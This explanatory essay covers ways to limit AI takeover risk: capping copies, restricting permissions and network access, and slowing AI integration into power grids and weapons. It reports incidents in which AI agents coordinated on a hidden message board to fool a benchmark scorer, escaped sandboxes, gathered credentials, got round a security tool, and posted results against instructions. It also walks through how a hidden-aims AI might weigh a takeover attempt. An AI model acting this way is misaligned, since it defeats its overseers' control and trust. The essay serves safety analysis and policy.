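Nobody has rerun the tests with fewer agents, so the effect of a cap is partly guesswork. If OpenAI had launched a tenth as many and the same proportion had found the board, about 120 would have participated. If each had the 0.1% chance of a breakthrough used earlier, the chance of at least one breakthrough would have been 11% instead of 70%. If each had a 2% chance, it would still have been 91%.

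The true figure may have been closer to the higher one. OpenAI reports that on July 9 two agents independently took control of the machine that hosted their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them. A cap might have helped in a different way, by making agents less likely to come across each other's messages. A newcomer would also gain much less from a board with three members than from one with hundreds.

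Communication probably mattered more than the number of agents. If the agents had stayed isolated, a discovery would have helped only the agent that made it, and none would have had a reason to sacrifice its own task for the others. Wijk and colleagues judged that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached several of the group's milestones alone. They were less sure how much the coordination helped overall, because some of it may have been a distraction. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period the researchers studied.

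OpenAI already intended to prevent the agents from communicating, so a rule against it would have added little. The agents had a new message board about two days after OpenAI erased their old one. Only a technical barrier that they couldn't get around would have helped.

Smaller reasoning budgets might also have helped, since OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. Activity on the board fell sharply when many agents stopped on July 12. This somewhat resembles a natural experiment in removing copies, but the attack was also producing nothing useful about the scorer, so activity may have been declining anyway.

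OpenAI could have removed most of the motive without running fewer agents by dropping the tasks that no model had ever solved. These were 198 of the 898 tasks but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. However, some of the unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, and very hard tasks are useful for measuring the strongest models.

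### Copies that fail together

Copies of one model tend to share its faults because they have the same weights, the numbers that training produces. If a model has a 1% chance of being misaligned, running a thousand copies creates roughly a 99% chance that none are misaligned and a 1% chance that all of them are, rather than producing about ten misaligned copies.

The July agents shared a false belief about the scorer that diverted much of their effort for days. Hundreds of agents working together did not correct it, because all of them were inclined to draw the same conclusion from the published paper describing the benchmark. They also responded alike to the attack, and over 90% of them took part. About 95% of them ran on one internal model and the rest on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

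Shared faults can also affect the checking. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read, so they gave most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a plainly deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators found no case of deliberate lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed one.

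Copies differ in what they have seen. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never used the board. Those that did sometimes fell into conflict, and a few did not join the attack. Amodei notes that models can show different personalities in different circumstances. How closely copies resemble each other in a given situation is therefore an empirical question, and it is central to a dispute about whether large numbers of copies make warning shots rarer.

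Suppose a thousand misaligned copies each have a 0.1% chance of openly misbehaving in a given month. If they behave independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one misbehaves that month, giving people a small, early warning. If they all respond identically to the same situation, the chance of any misbehaviour falls to 0.1%, but all thousand would misbehave at once.

Karnofsky leans towards the more worrying possibility. He compares AIs to people who would like to overthrow their government, and who mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks and wait for a chance to act together. There would be scattered incidents, but the change from peace to fighting could be quick.

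In July, however, the large number of agents made the problem easier to see. Their activity caused an outage days before the attack, and investigators afterwards had tens of thousands of their messages to read. A single careful agent might have left little trace. But these agents were trying to fool a scorer and took few precautions against people. A group that expected people to shut it down would have good reason to hide its activity. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one people get.

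### Ways to cap copies

The most direct method is to count instances and refuse to start more than a set number. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do this easily, but it may undercount if it counts sessions. OpenAI trains its frontier models to launch small teams of sub-agents when they have a tool for it, so a limit of 100 sessions might allow 500 working agents.

A count of copies also leaves out their speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for rapid AI progress, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. A register of instances would show one million, but they would do as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed. Limiting how long each copy may run does not fully solve this, because a copy can pass on its work. In July the founder of the message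 board sent its notes to an agent with more budget left, which continued the work.

A developer could instead give each project a budget of computing power. Sub-agents and faster copies use up the budget sooner, so it limits both. However, a budget of 1,000 agent-hours allows either one agent for six weeks or a thousand agents for an hour, and the thousand agents may be far more dangerous. A developer worried about sudden coordinated action would also have to limit how fast a project can use its budget.

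Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who wants governments to prevent superintelligence, proposes two legal caps on AI computation in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025). Under the caps, which he sets out in the chapter *How to not build AGI*, no AI output could draw on more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, including the computation used to train the model, and no AI system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. He roughly estimates that the second cap is equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

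The essay's *Appendixes* define the rate as the computation that goes into producing the next output, divided by the time since the last one. Any computation that could have changed the output counts, unless there is a clear reason to think it had no influence. If a system combines answers from fifty sub-agents, the computation of all fifty counts towards its limit, so it cannot get more capacity by splitting itself up.

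Chips would help enforce the caps. Each chip would perform a licensed amount of computation and then need new permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold it. Each chip could also be limited to connecting with chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. Aguirre proposes starting with American rules and then seeking an agreement among the countries that make advanced chips, overseen by a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

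On Karnofsky's figures, Aguirre's speed cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second is enough to run a million copies of a human-level AI, so it does little to prevent large groups of them. Aguirre's cap on total computation, 10²⁷ FLOP, would do more, since Karnofsky assumed a training run a thousand times larger. But if developers learn to build human-level AI with less computation than that cap, a single system could legally consist of something like a million copies.

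Aguirre acknowledges that better algorithms would weaken his caps. He cites a study that found the computation needed for a given level of image recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, three years of progress would let a capped system do about 16 times as much. Regulators could lower the caps, but as chips became faster the rules would cover smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single chips. He also expects objections about privacy and surveillance.

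| Does the cap restrain... | Instance count | Compute budget | Cap on inference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents? | Only if each one counts | Yes | Yes |
| Faster copies? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Many copies in a short burst? | Yes | No | Yes |
| More copies through better algorithms? | Yes | No | No |

Unauthorised contact between copies is a problem for all three if the cap applies to each project or system separately. Under Aguirre's definition, agents that exchange answers on a secret message board belong to one system, so their computation should be counted together. But OpenAI thought its agents were isolated and would have counted each one separately. A cap on the total for a whole company avoids this problem, but it also restricts the company's ordinary business.

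Caps that apply only to the leading AI companies also leave out much of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI finds that these companies do not use most of the world's AI computing power, although OpenAI and Anthropic may take a larger share over the next few years. Smaller developers and people running open-weight models, which anyone can download, probably use some of the rest. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can no longer control how many copies run.

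## Limits on permissions and on access to networks and computing

Capping the number of copies does not limit what each copy can access. One agent with a bank's administrator passwords may be more dangerous than a thousand agents that can only answer questions. Developers and their customers therefore also have to decide which systems an agent can use and what it may do there.

### Context, affordances and permissions

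Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposed a framework for making these decisions, intended for companies and officials to use immediately. Researchers disagree about which capabilities an AI would need to escape human control, and how much of each, so rules based on capabilities would be hard to write. The framework instead covers three things outside the model that people can already change: its deployment context, affordances and permissions.

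An AI's deployment context is both where it works and what job it does there. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army shares an environment with one that helps the same army choose targets, but only the second is in a high-stakes context. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and could set off further failures before people have time to respond. Their examples are critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. They include AI research because AIs that speed it up might make capabilities grow very quickly.

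What an agent can do depends on both its affordances and its permissions. It might be able to open and read a social media site but have no permission to post. It might also have permission to post but no connection to the site, so the permission is useless until someone adds the connection.

For each affordance or permission, Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether the task requires it, what else it would make possible, and whether the AI could talk people into granting more. They apply these questions to an assistant that manages someone's email. The assistant loses internet access because the user can supply any information it needs. It may archive messages but not delete them, since the user can undo archiving. It can see when the user is busy but not what the appointments are, and it can attach files from only one folder.

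### A coding agent's requests

The same questions apply to a more powerful agent. Suppose a software company wants an agent to fix bugs in its billing program. The engineer setting it up asks for access to the code, an email account, a cloud account for renting computers over the internet, and the right to create credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let their holder into a system).

The company first considers the context. Fixing an ordinary billing program is probably not high-stakes, but fixing one that runs a national payment network would be. The company also finds that code changes go live automatically, so one bad change could reach every customer within minutes. It therefore turns off automatic release for the agent's work.

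A company's AI agent may need to tell engineers what it has changed. An email account would allow this, but would also let the agent write to anyone. If the company instead lets the agent comment in its bug tracker, which only staff can read, the agent could still try to persuade the staff. But it could not email strangers for help, sign up for services that require an email address, or email the company's code to someone else.

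The agent also needs a computer to test its changes on. With a full cloud account, it could rent as many machines as the company's credit allowed. The company instead gives it one test machine of fixed size, with no outside connection, and erases the machine when the job ends. This prevents the agent from using a cloud account to get more computing power or to keep a program running after the task ends.

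The company refuses outright to let the agent create credentials. Instead, it issues the agent a key that gives access only to the billing code and expires after two hours. This is the most important refusal, even though the request looks like a minor convenience. An agent that could create its own keys might give itself wider access or keep a spare for later, and the company's other refusals would then hold only if the agent chose not to get around them.

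Finally, the agent may read the code and propose changes, but a person has to accept them. This only partly prevents the agent from gaining power, because its code will eventually run on machines that have much more access than it does. A flaw hidden in that code could later give someone, possibly another agent, access to those machines. Permissions cannot remove this risk, since writing code is the agent's job, so the company has to rely on reviewers to find the flaw.

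Stix and colleagues advise repeating the whole exercise at regular intervals and whenever the risk changes, for instance when a more capable model replaces the old one.

### Least privilege

Security engineers call the rule behind these decisions least privilege. Each person or program gets only the access that its task requires.

The rule is hard to apply because permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can both read confidential files and send messages can leak the files, though neither permission alone would let it do so. Ten permissions make 45 pairs to check, and thirty make 435, so a short list is much easier to assess. If several agents can communicate, the company also has to consider what they could do with all their permissions combined.

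OpenAI tightened security on its research systems after the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, meaning access that stays on whether or not anyone needs it. It also strengthened its network controls so that an intruder who takes over one workload does not automatically gain access to others.

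### Levels of autonomy

A company with hundreds of agents may want a quicker way to sort them than going through every permission. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a five-level scale of autonomy, which the table applies to the coding agent.

| Level | What the AI system does | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only responds to direct prompts | Explains a bug when an engineer asks |
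| 1 | Uses tools within a single turn, with human confirmation | Runs one test after the engineer agrees |
| 2 | Carries out plans of several steps, with human checkpoints | Writes and tests a fix, then waits for approval |
| 3 | Works for long periods with delegated authority over external actions | Fixes bugs all week and releases the changes itself |
| 4 | Can acquire resources, start sub-agents or modify its own deployment | Rents more machines and starts other agents to share the work |

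The engineer's original requests would have put the agent at level 4, because it could have rented machines and created credentials. The company's decisions leave it at level 2, although the model is the same.

Toh and Jain also assess a system's capability, the field it works in, its purpose and its safety record. The most worrying assessment determines who may use the system. Levels 3 and 4 push even a moderately capable model towards the most restricted tier, where only vetted organisations get access and the provider records what they do. Toh and Jain justify this by arguing that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any single malfunction.

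Level 4 is so broad that it covers both an agent that starts two sub-agents within a fixed budget and one that can open unlimited cloud accounts, though the second is a much greater takeover risk. It is also unclear whether the levels describe what an agent is allowed to do or what it can manage to do. OpenAI intended each of its July agents to work in isolation, but they recruited one another and took over machines, so a rating based on their permissions would have been too low.

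### The access that matters most

Most things an AI can be given access to, such as a printer, matter little for takeover. The live internet, cloud accounts, credentials and the developer's research cluster matter far more, because an AI can use each of them to get further access.

An agent with live internet access can reach people who never agreed to deal with it, and systems that may be much less secure than the developer's. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. Giving an agent a stored copy of the web instead avoids most of this danger, because the agent can read the pages but cannot send messages, open accounts or attack websites.

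A cloud account gives an agent computing power that the developer may not be monitoring and that a cap on copies may not cover. To copy itself there, the agent would also need its own weights, but without them it could still run other software, including open-weight models.

Credentials can give an agent every other kind of access, and they can outlast the agent that obtained them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal systems. On the same day, in a separate test, another OpenAI model obtained a new administrator credential using something earlier agents had left behind, so shutting down those agents would not have been enough to remove the access they had gained.

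A developer trains and tests its models on a group of computers called the research cluster. The cluster may hold the models' weights, the code that trains their successors and the tools that monitor them, along with a great deal of computing power. An AI that controlled a cluster might copy itself, change the aims of the next model and hide what it had done without using the internet. Cutting the cluster off from the outside world would therefore not block some of the most serious routes to takeover.

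### Instructions and barriers

A developer can tell an agent not to use the internet or run it on a machine that has no connection. The instruction works only if the agent obeys, and a misaligned AI may stop obeying once disobeying would serve its goals. Instructions therefore do little to raise the takeover threshold, but a barrier such as a missing connection can raise it even if the AI tries to get past it.

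OpenAI has described a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, had agents try to break into a simulated network. The institute set the boundary only in the task instructions. It left the agents connected to the live internet and did not explicitly tell them how they could use it. While looking for a way into the network, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on the internet. Along the way, it registered accounts with outside companies and used a credential that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. The institute thinks the missing guidance may have contributed. Clear instructions are still useful, if only because they make it easier to tell disobedience from misunderstanding.

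Leaving access turned off is also a weaker safeguard than blocking it. OpenAI had not enabled internet access or contact between agents in many of the training environments it used before the Hugging Face intrusion, yet agents gained both.

### A model that posted in public

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a case in which an instruction and a barrier both failed. The model involved could work by itself for very long periods and had earlier disproved a well-known geometry conjecture. OpenAI was letting some staff use it under monitoring. In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement.

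OpenAI had told the model to report results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's rules called for submitting them to a public website. The model followed the contest's rules, spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, and posted its result publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task when they met the same obstacle.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The leak did no obvious harm, but OpenAI could not undo it. If the model had released something dangerous, withdrawing it would not have undone that either.

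The model's instructions conflicted, so it is hard to say how misaligned it was. It may have misjudged which rule took priority. OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, so one given at the start might have less effect days later. But that does not explain why the model spent an hour getting past a barrier.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. A security tool blocked its first attempt, but the model then got past the tool and told its user what it was doing. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not, so a system that approves actions one at a time may miss the problem.

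OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep track of its instructions, and built a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one of these, the model had no good reason to explore other machines assigned to the same employee or to try, unsuccessfully, to get into colleagues' machines, but it did both. That did little damage, but an agent that explores a research cluster may come across credentials or model weights.

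Limited access then resumed, and OpenAI reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is a short record, and it covers only one closely monitored model. OpenAI published this result on the same day that it traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents.

### The September training run

Two months later, on September 20, a barrier failed during the training of an OpenAI agent. The agent was trying to identify a person from clues about a blog post, and was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, its search tool returned irrelevant results, so it tried other search engines but could not reach them. It guessed that the question came from a public benchmark and looked there for the answer, also without success. It then tested its network access and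 found a gap that let it query an outside chatbot.

An agent assigned only to identify a blogger tested a chatbot by asking it for the capital of France. After the chatbot answered correctly, the agent sent it 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and the other four asked for ways to get wider access to the web. The agent had started looking for more affordances because they would have helped with that task too.

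OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training run was safe enough to carry out, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, but monitoring raised the alarm within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). An automatic shutdown should have followed but didn't, and there was confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The delay hardly mattered for 18 questions to a chatbot, but it would have mattered a great deal if the agent had been copying weights or attacking another company.

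The training process already penalised this kind of behaviour, and the agent did it anyway. Penalties can change a model's behaviour only after it has acted, so penalties cannot replace barriers during training. OpenAI abandoned the run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access.

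How much a second block helps depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose each block fails against one attempt in a hundred. If their failures are unrelated, both fail against one attempt in ten thousand. If a shared configuration mistake also opens both at once for one attempt in a thousand, an attempt is about eleven times as likely to succeed, and nearly all of the risk comes from the shared mistake.

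OpenAI resumed training on October 1, with live internet access removed for all its frontier models, and published details of its new defences on October 23. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI's new standard requires limits to hold even against an agent's sustained and sophisticated attempts to get past them. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes several layers of protection, intended to stop an agent that gets past one barrier from going further.

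OpenAI tested these defences by having teams of its most capable hacking agents attack them. A statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from OpenAI's monitors. This does not rule out difficult or conspicuous routes. The agents did find previously unknown software flaws, ways out of the virtual machines that separate them from the rest of the system, and a way for supposedly isolated agents to communicate. OpenAI says it used the findings to strengthen its defences. UA.News reports that on the day OpenAI published these results, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

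These tests are good evidence that barriers can be improved, but they do not rule out serious remaining gaps. A future model might also find a flaw that today's agents missed.

### Whether useful agents need broad access

The main objection to these limits is that an agent with little access is not very useful. Stix and colleagues accept that their framework has this drawback. They expect that as AIs become more capable, companies and governments will have growing incentives to give them wide permissions, including in high-stakes contexts.

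Engineers raise a more practical version of the objection. In September, an anonymous security engineer at OpenAI complained on X that nearly all his posts drew replies telling the company to disconnect its models from the internet. He explained that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments. Steven Adler, a former researcher at the company, argued in Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in practice mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefits would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

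Immediately after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a safer, more limited way to run code, then examined the remaining workloads one by one. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards has been very costly and has delayed its research.

But OpenAI found a way to work without most of the access it had removed. ETV Bharat reports that by October the company had concluded that training and most testing do not need the live internet. Agents could practise browsing on stored pages. Adler was objecting to the more drastic step of disconnecting a data centre, which also cuts off the people who work on it. OpenAI disconnected only the models, so much of the safety benefit may be available without the drawback that worried him.

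When an agent needs real access, a company can grant it for one task and a short time. Suppose an agent does 20 tasks a week, one after another, and each requires two of the company's 40 systems for an hour. If the company leaves every system open to the agent all week, the agent has 40 × 168 = 6,720 system-hours of access. If the company opens only what each task needs, the agent has 20 × 2 × 1 = 40 system-hours, or 1/168 as much. The agent also never has access to more than two systems at once, so a plan that requires three at the same time will fail.

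This advantage shrinks if many copies work at once. Twenty agents doing the 20 tasks in the same hour could together have access to all 40 systems, and if they could communicate, they might be able to act as one agent with access to everything. Short grants also work best for short tasks. An agent that works on a problem for two weeks needs either two weeks of access or a person who keeps renewing it, and renewals are only useful if that person reads the requests. A time limit also does not protect against actions that cannot be undone. OpenAI's long-horizon model took an hour to reach the public internet, and its post spread before the company could withdraw it.

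Some jobs require dangerous access. An agent that manages a company's cloud accounts has to rent machines and may have to create credentials. The company can cap the agent's spending and have someone approve each new credential, but the agent can't do the job if the company refuses these permissions altogether. The company therefore has to rely on oversight or have people do the job. Stix and colleagues think people should reject a few deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

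## Slower integration into critical systems

Operators of power grids, payment networks and military commands can also keep AI out of a system, or limit it to giving advice, until they have better reason to trust it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) identifies three features of an AI's surroundings that affect the risk of losing control of it: its access (affordances), its permissions, and the importance of the systems it works with (criticality). An AI that reads sensor data from a national grid works in a highly critical setting, but it may be unable to change anything. An agent with a travel agency's cloud account has broad access in a setting of little importance. An AI that is allowed to open and close the grid's switches without asking anyone rates high on all three.

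### An AI that is already inside

Integration lowers the takeover threshold partly because an AI that already runs a system does not have to break into it. In the earlier red-team example, an AI with a 55% chance at each of five steps completed them all about 5% of the time. Suppose an outside AI needs those five steps to seize a power grid. An AI that the grid company has put in charge of its control room can skip the first three, which include entering the company's network and obtaining an operator's password. Its chance of completing the other two is 0.55², or about 30%.

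Integration also makes it harder for people to switch off an AI they suspect is misaligned. If an AI runs the power grid and nobody else can, switching it off may cause a blackout. Suppose that leaving a misaligned AI in charge would do 1,000 units of harm. If trained staff are ready to take over, switching it off does 5 units of harm, which is justified once the chance of misalignment exceeds 0.5%. If no staff are ready, switching it off does 200 units of harm and the threshold rises to 20%, a level of suspicion that an AI hiding its aims may never arouse.

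An AI could count on this hesitation. The earlier calculation valued a failed takeover attempt at 0 for the AI, because people would shut it down. If people had to keep it running, failure might be worth 10. With success worth 100 and cooperation worth 20, the chance of success at which an attempt is as good for the AI as cooperating would then fall from 20% to about 11%.

How much an operator gives up depends on the job it assigns to the AI.

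| Job of an AI at a grid company | What it can change by itself | If staff switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Studies future demand on a separate computer | Nothing | Planning slows down |
| Advises the control room | Nothing, but staff may follow bad advice | Staff decide with less information |
| Isolates faulty lines | Parts of the network | Repairs take longer |
| Balances the whole grid second by second | Supply to everyone | People may be too slow to take over |

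An AI that controlled one power grid could use it to threaten people, though this would not give it control of a country. The danger grows if copies of the same model also run the telephone network and the banks.

### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues expect society to drift into what they call a state of vulnerability, in which an AI has enough capability, resources, affordances and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could get them by itself, and only a trigger is missing. Their definition of loss of control ranges from great damage that people can contain only with difficulty to human extinction. Their state of vulnerability is therefore broader than Carlsmith's global vulnerability, which concerns AIs that could disempower everyone.

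The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", a fault in an AI that has no misaligned aims. In one harmless example, when users asked an early OpenAI model about a certain very rare string of letters, it explained the word "distribute" instead.

People could create the state of vulnerability by putting advanced AI in charge of critical systems, or an AI could create it by getting around its restrictions. Stix and colleagues expect that incentives will eventually lead people to grant AI wide permissions, and Bengio and colleagues warn that competition may push companies to spend less on safeguards.

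Stix and colleagues then argue that a loss of control would probably follow eventually, because nobody can guarantee that an AI will never malfunction, and every new permission or setting adds another chance that it will. But the total risk can stay small if the yearly risk falls fast enough, even if it never reaches zero. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one loss of control in a century is about 63%. If it starts at 1% and halves each year, the total never exceeds about 2%. Their conclusion therefore depends on whether safeguards improve faster than integration spreads, which they do not try to estimate. They do accept that good safeguards might prevent a loss of control indefinitely.

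The argument is also stronger for accidents than for takeover. A malfunction in a power grid's AI could black out a region, but a faulty program with no aims of its own has no reason to resist the engineers repairing it.

### How dependence becomes hard to reverse

A grid company that adopts AI may struggle to go back to manual control if it has closed the night shift, let the manuals go out of date and removed the old control panels. Each of these savings is reasonable while the AI works well. The remaining staff also get less practice at running the grid themselves.

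*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) collects evidence that skills decline this way. In one study, 19 experienced endoscopists used AI for 12 weeks to help find growths in the bowel. When they worked without it again, their detection rate was 21% lower. In another, 38% of airline pilots who had long relied on autopilots failed basic tests of situational awareness in a simulator. The pilots had kept most of their manual handling skills, which they still used.

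Park and colleagues built a mathematical model of the process. It describes human skill H and the share of work delegated to AI, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning, at a rate set by α. People learn only from the work they still do, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small constant ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning. The second term represents forgetting, at a rate set by β.

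If people delegate everything, D is 1 and the learning term disappears, so after a time t they retain a fraction e^(−βt) of their skill. With β set to 0.02 per week, they would retain about 79% after 12 weeks, which matches the endoscopists' result, and about 35% after a year.

If people then take all the work back, D is 0. Someone with half the full skill (H = 0.5) relearns at a rate of 0.51 × 0.5 × α, or 0.255α. Someone with no skill starts relearning at 0.01α, which is about 25 times slower.

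In a second equation, people delegate more when AI outperforms them and when others delegate. Park and colleagues' main simulations also assume that AI can do 70% of the tasks and fails 5% of the time, and that social pressure to use it is moderate. On their scale of AI ability, 1 is roughly a human expert. Human skill stays above 0.80 when AI ability is below 0.80, but falls to about 0.59 when AI ability is 0.85 and to 0.16 when it is 0.90.

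The evidence for these numbers is too weak to base policy on. For each profession, Park and colleagues fitted one forgetting rate to one measurement, so the close fit does not confirm the model, as they acknowledge. They treated a 38% failure rate among pilots as if the average pilot had lost 38% of the skill. The near-irreversibility depends heavily on the chosen value of ε. The equations also have no term for hiring skilled people from elsewhere. A single grid company could hire them, but this would not help much if every grid company had let the same skills lapse.

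In Park and colleagues' simulation, people required to do 20% of tasks without AI retained 92% more skill than in the baseline, though their skill may still have been low if the baseline was low. Occasional AI failures also helped, because they forced people to practise. A grid operator could get a similar benefit by scheduling shifts with the AI switched off. These shifts would also show whether staff could still manage without it, which is otherwise hard to know.

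### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think slow integration is both desirable and likely. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in control.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. Growing capability is dangerous if it gives an AI power, and enough power could lead to a loss of control. They expect capability to keep growing and propose limiting power, with measures such as least privilege, regular audits and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit. They favor these limits even though they consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. Many people who worry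 about superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a very capable AI from gaining power, so they focus instead on giving it the right aims.

They also predict that adoption will stay slow wherever mistakes are costly. They had reviewed about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals would do, such as commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Complex models often fail in ways that testing misses. A tool made by the health software company Epic to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already spotted the problem.

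Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to demand reliable performance in less important jobs before letting an AI make consequential decisions. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally and stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important.

Promoting AIs slowly from minor jobs to critical ones works well against AIs that are incompetent or too literal. It works less well against an AI above the concealment threshold, which could behave perfectly in every minor job to get the major one. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem. They argue that developers can inspect a model's internal workings and use other AIs to help detect deception, and that defences elsewhere in society provide a backup. They may be right, but developers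 have not solved the problem yet. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before deployment less reliable. Slow promotion still gives people more time to find better evidence.

### How slow adoption has been

The energy industry fits the prediction fairly well. In an October 2025 survey cited by the trade magazine POWER, 96% of more than 160 executives at utilities, oil and gas companies and renewable energy firms called AI a strategic focus, but 42% were still exploring it or in the early stages of using it. The magazine's examples of what utilities are trying are mostly modest, such as cameras that spot cracked poles and chatbots that tell customers when their power will return.

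More ambitious tools were mostly still in laboratories in 2026. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes a project by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon to test AI for grid operators in the laboratory's control room, with the aim of supporting human oversight. In November, an official at Argonne National Laboratory said a new model, tested in demonstration projects, could calculate the state of a grid 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, according to MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026).

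Some AI already acts on the power grid. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that operators use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, and that AI is helping to create a grid that changes faster than people can respond. The US government wants to expand this use. In July 2026 the Department of Energy announced 278 research projects, several of them on grid operations. One will develop AI agents for the local networks that deliver power to customers, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

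Finance is a less reassuring precedent. Automated high-speed trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators then introduced new circuit breakers, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as evidence that governments can regulate risky uses as they appear. But regulators added these safeguards only after traders had automated a critical market and it had failed. That approach is tolerable only if people can recover from the first failure.

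Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because much of it is secret and armed forces compete in unusual ways. This is a serious gap, since weapons could be among the most useful things for an AI attempting a takeover. Campaigners say armed drones that can choose and strike targets by themselves have appeared in a few conflicts, but not widely, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Military adoption therefore also looks limited so far, but the fear of losing a war gives armies much less reason to wait than utilities, which worry about causing blackouts.

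### Rules for particular sectors

The case for keeping AI out of critical systems is strongest for nuclear weapons, but governments have not agreed on a binding rule. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France were among those voting against. Because most of the main nuclear powers rejected the resolution, it does little to restrain them, though their votes do not show that they intend to let AI launch weapons.

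India told the UN in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The resolution goes further and also covers the systems that inform that decision. If an AI tells a president that missiles will land in eight minutes and nobody can check, the president still formally decides, but the AI's warning largely determines the choice.

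Talks on other autonomous weapons have made little progress. About 100 countries supported regulating weapons that operate with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. Africanews reports that the talks ended in November 2026 with a promise of further discussions within two years.

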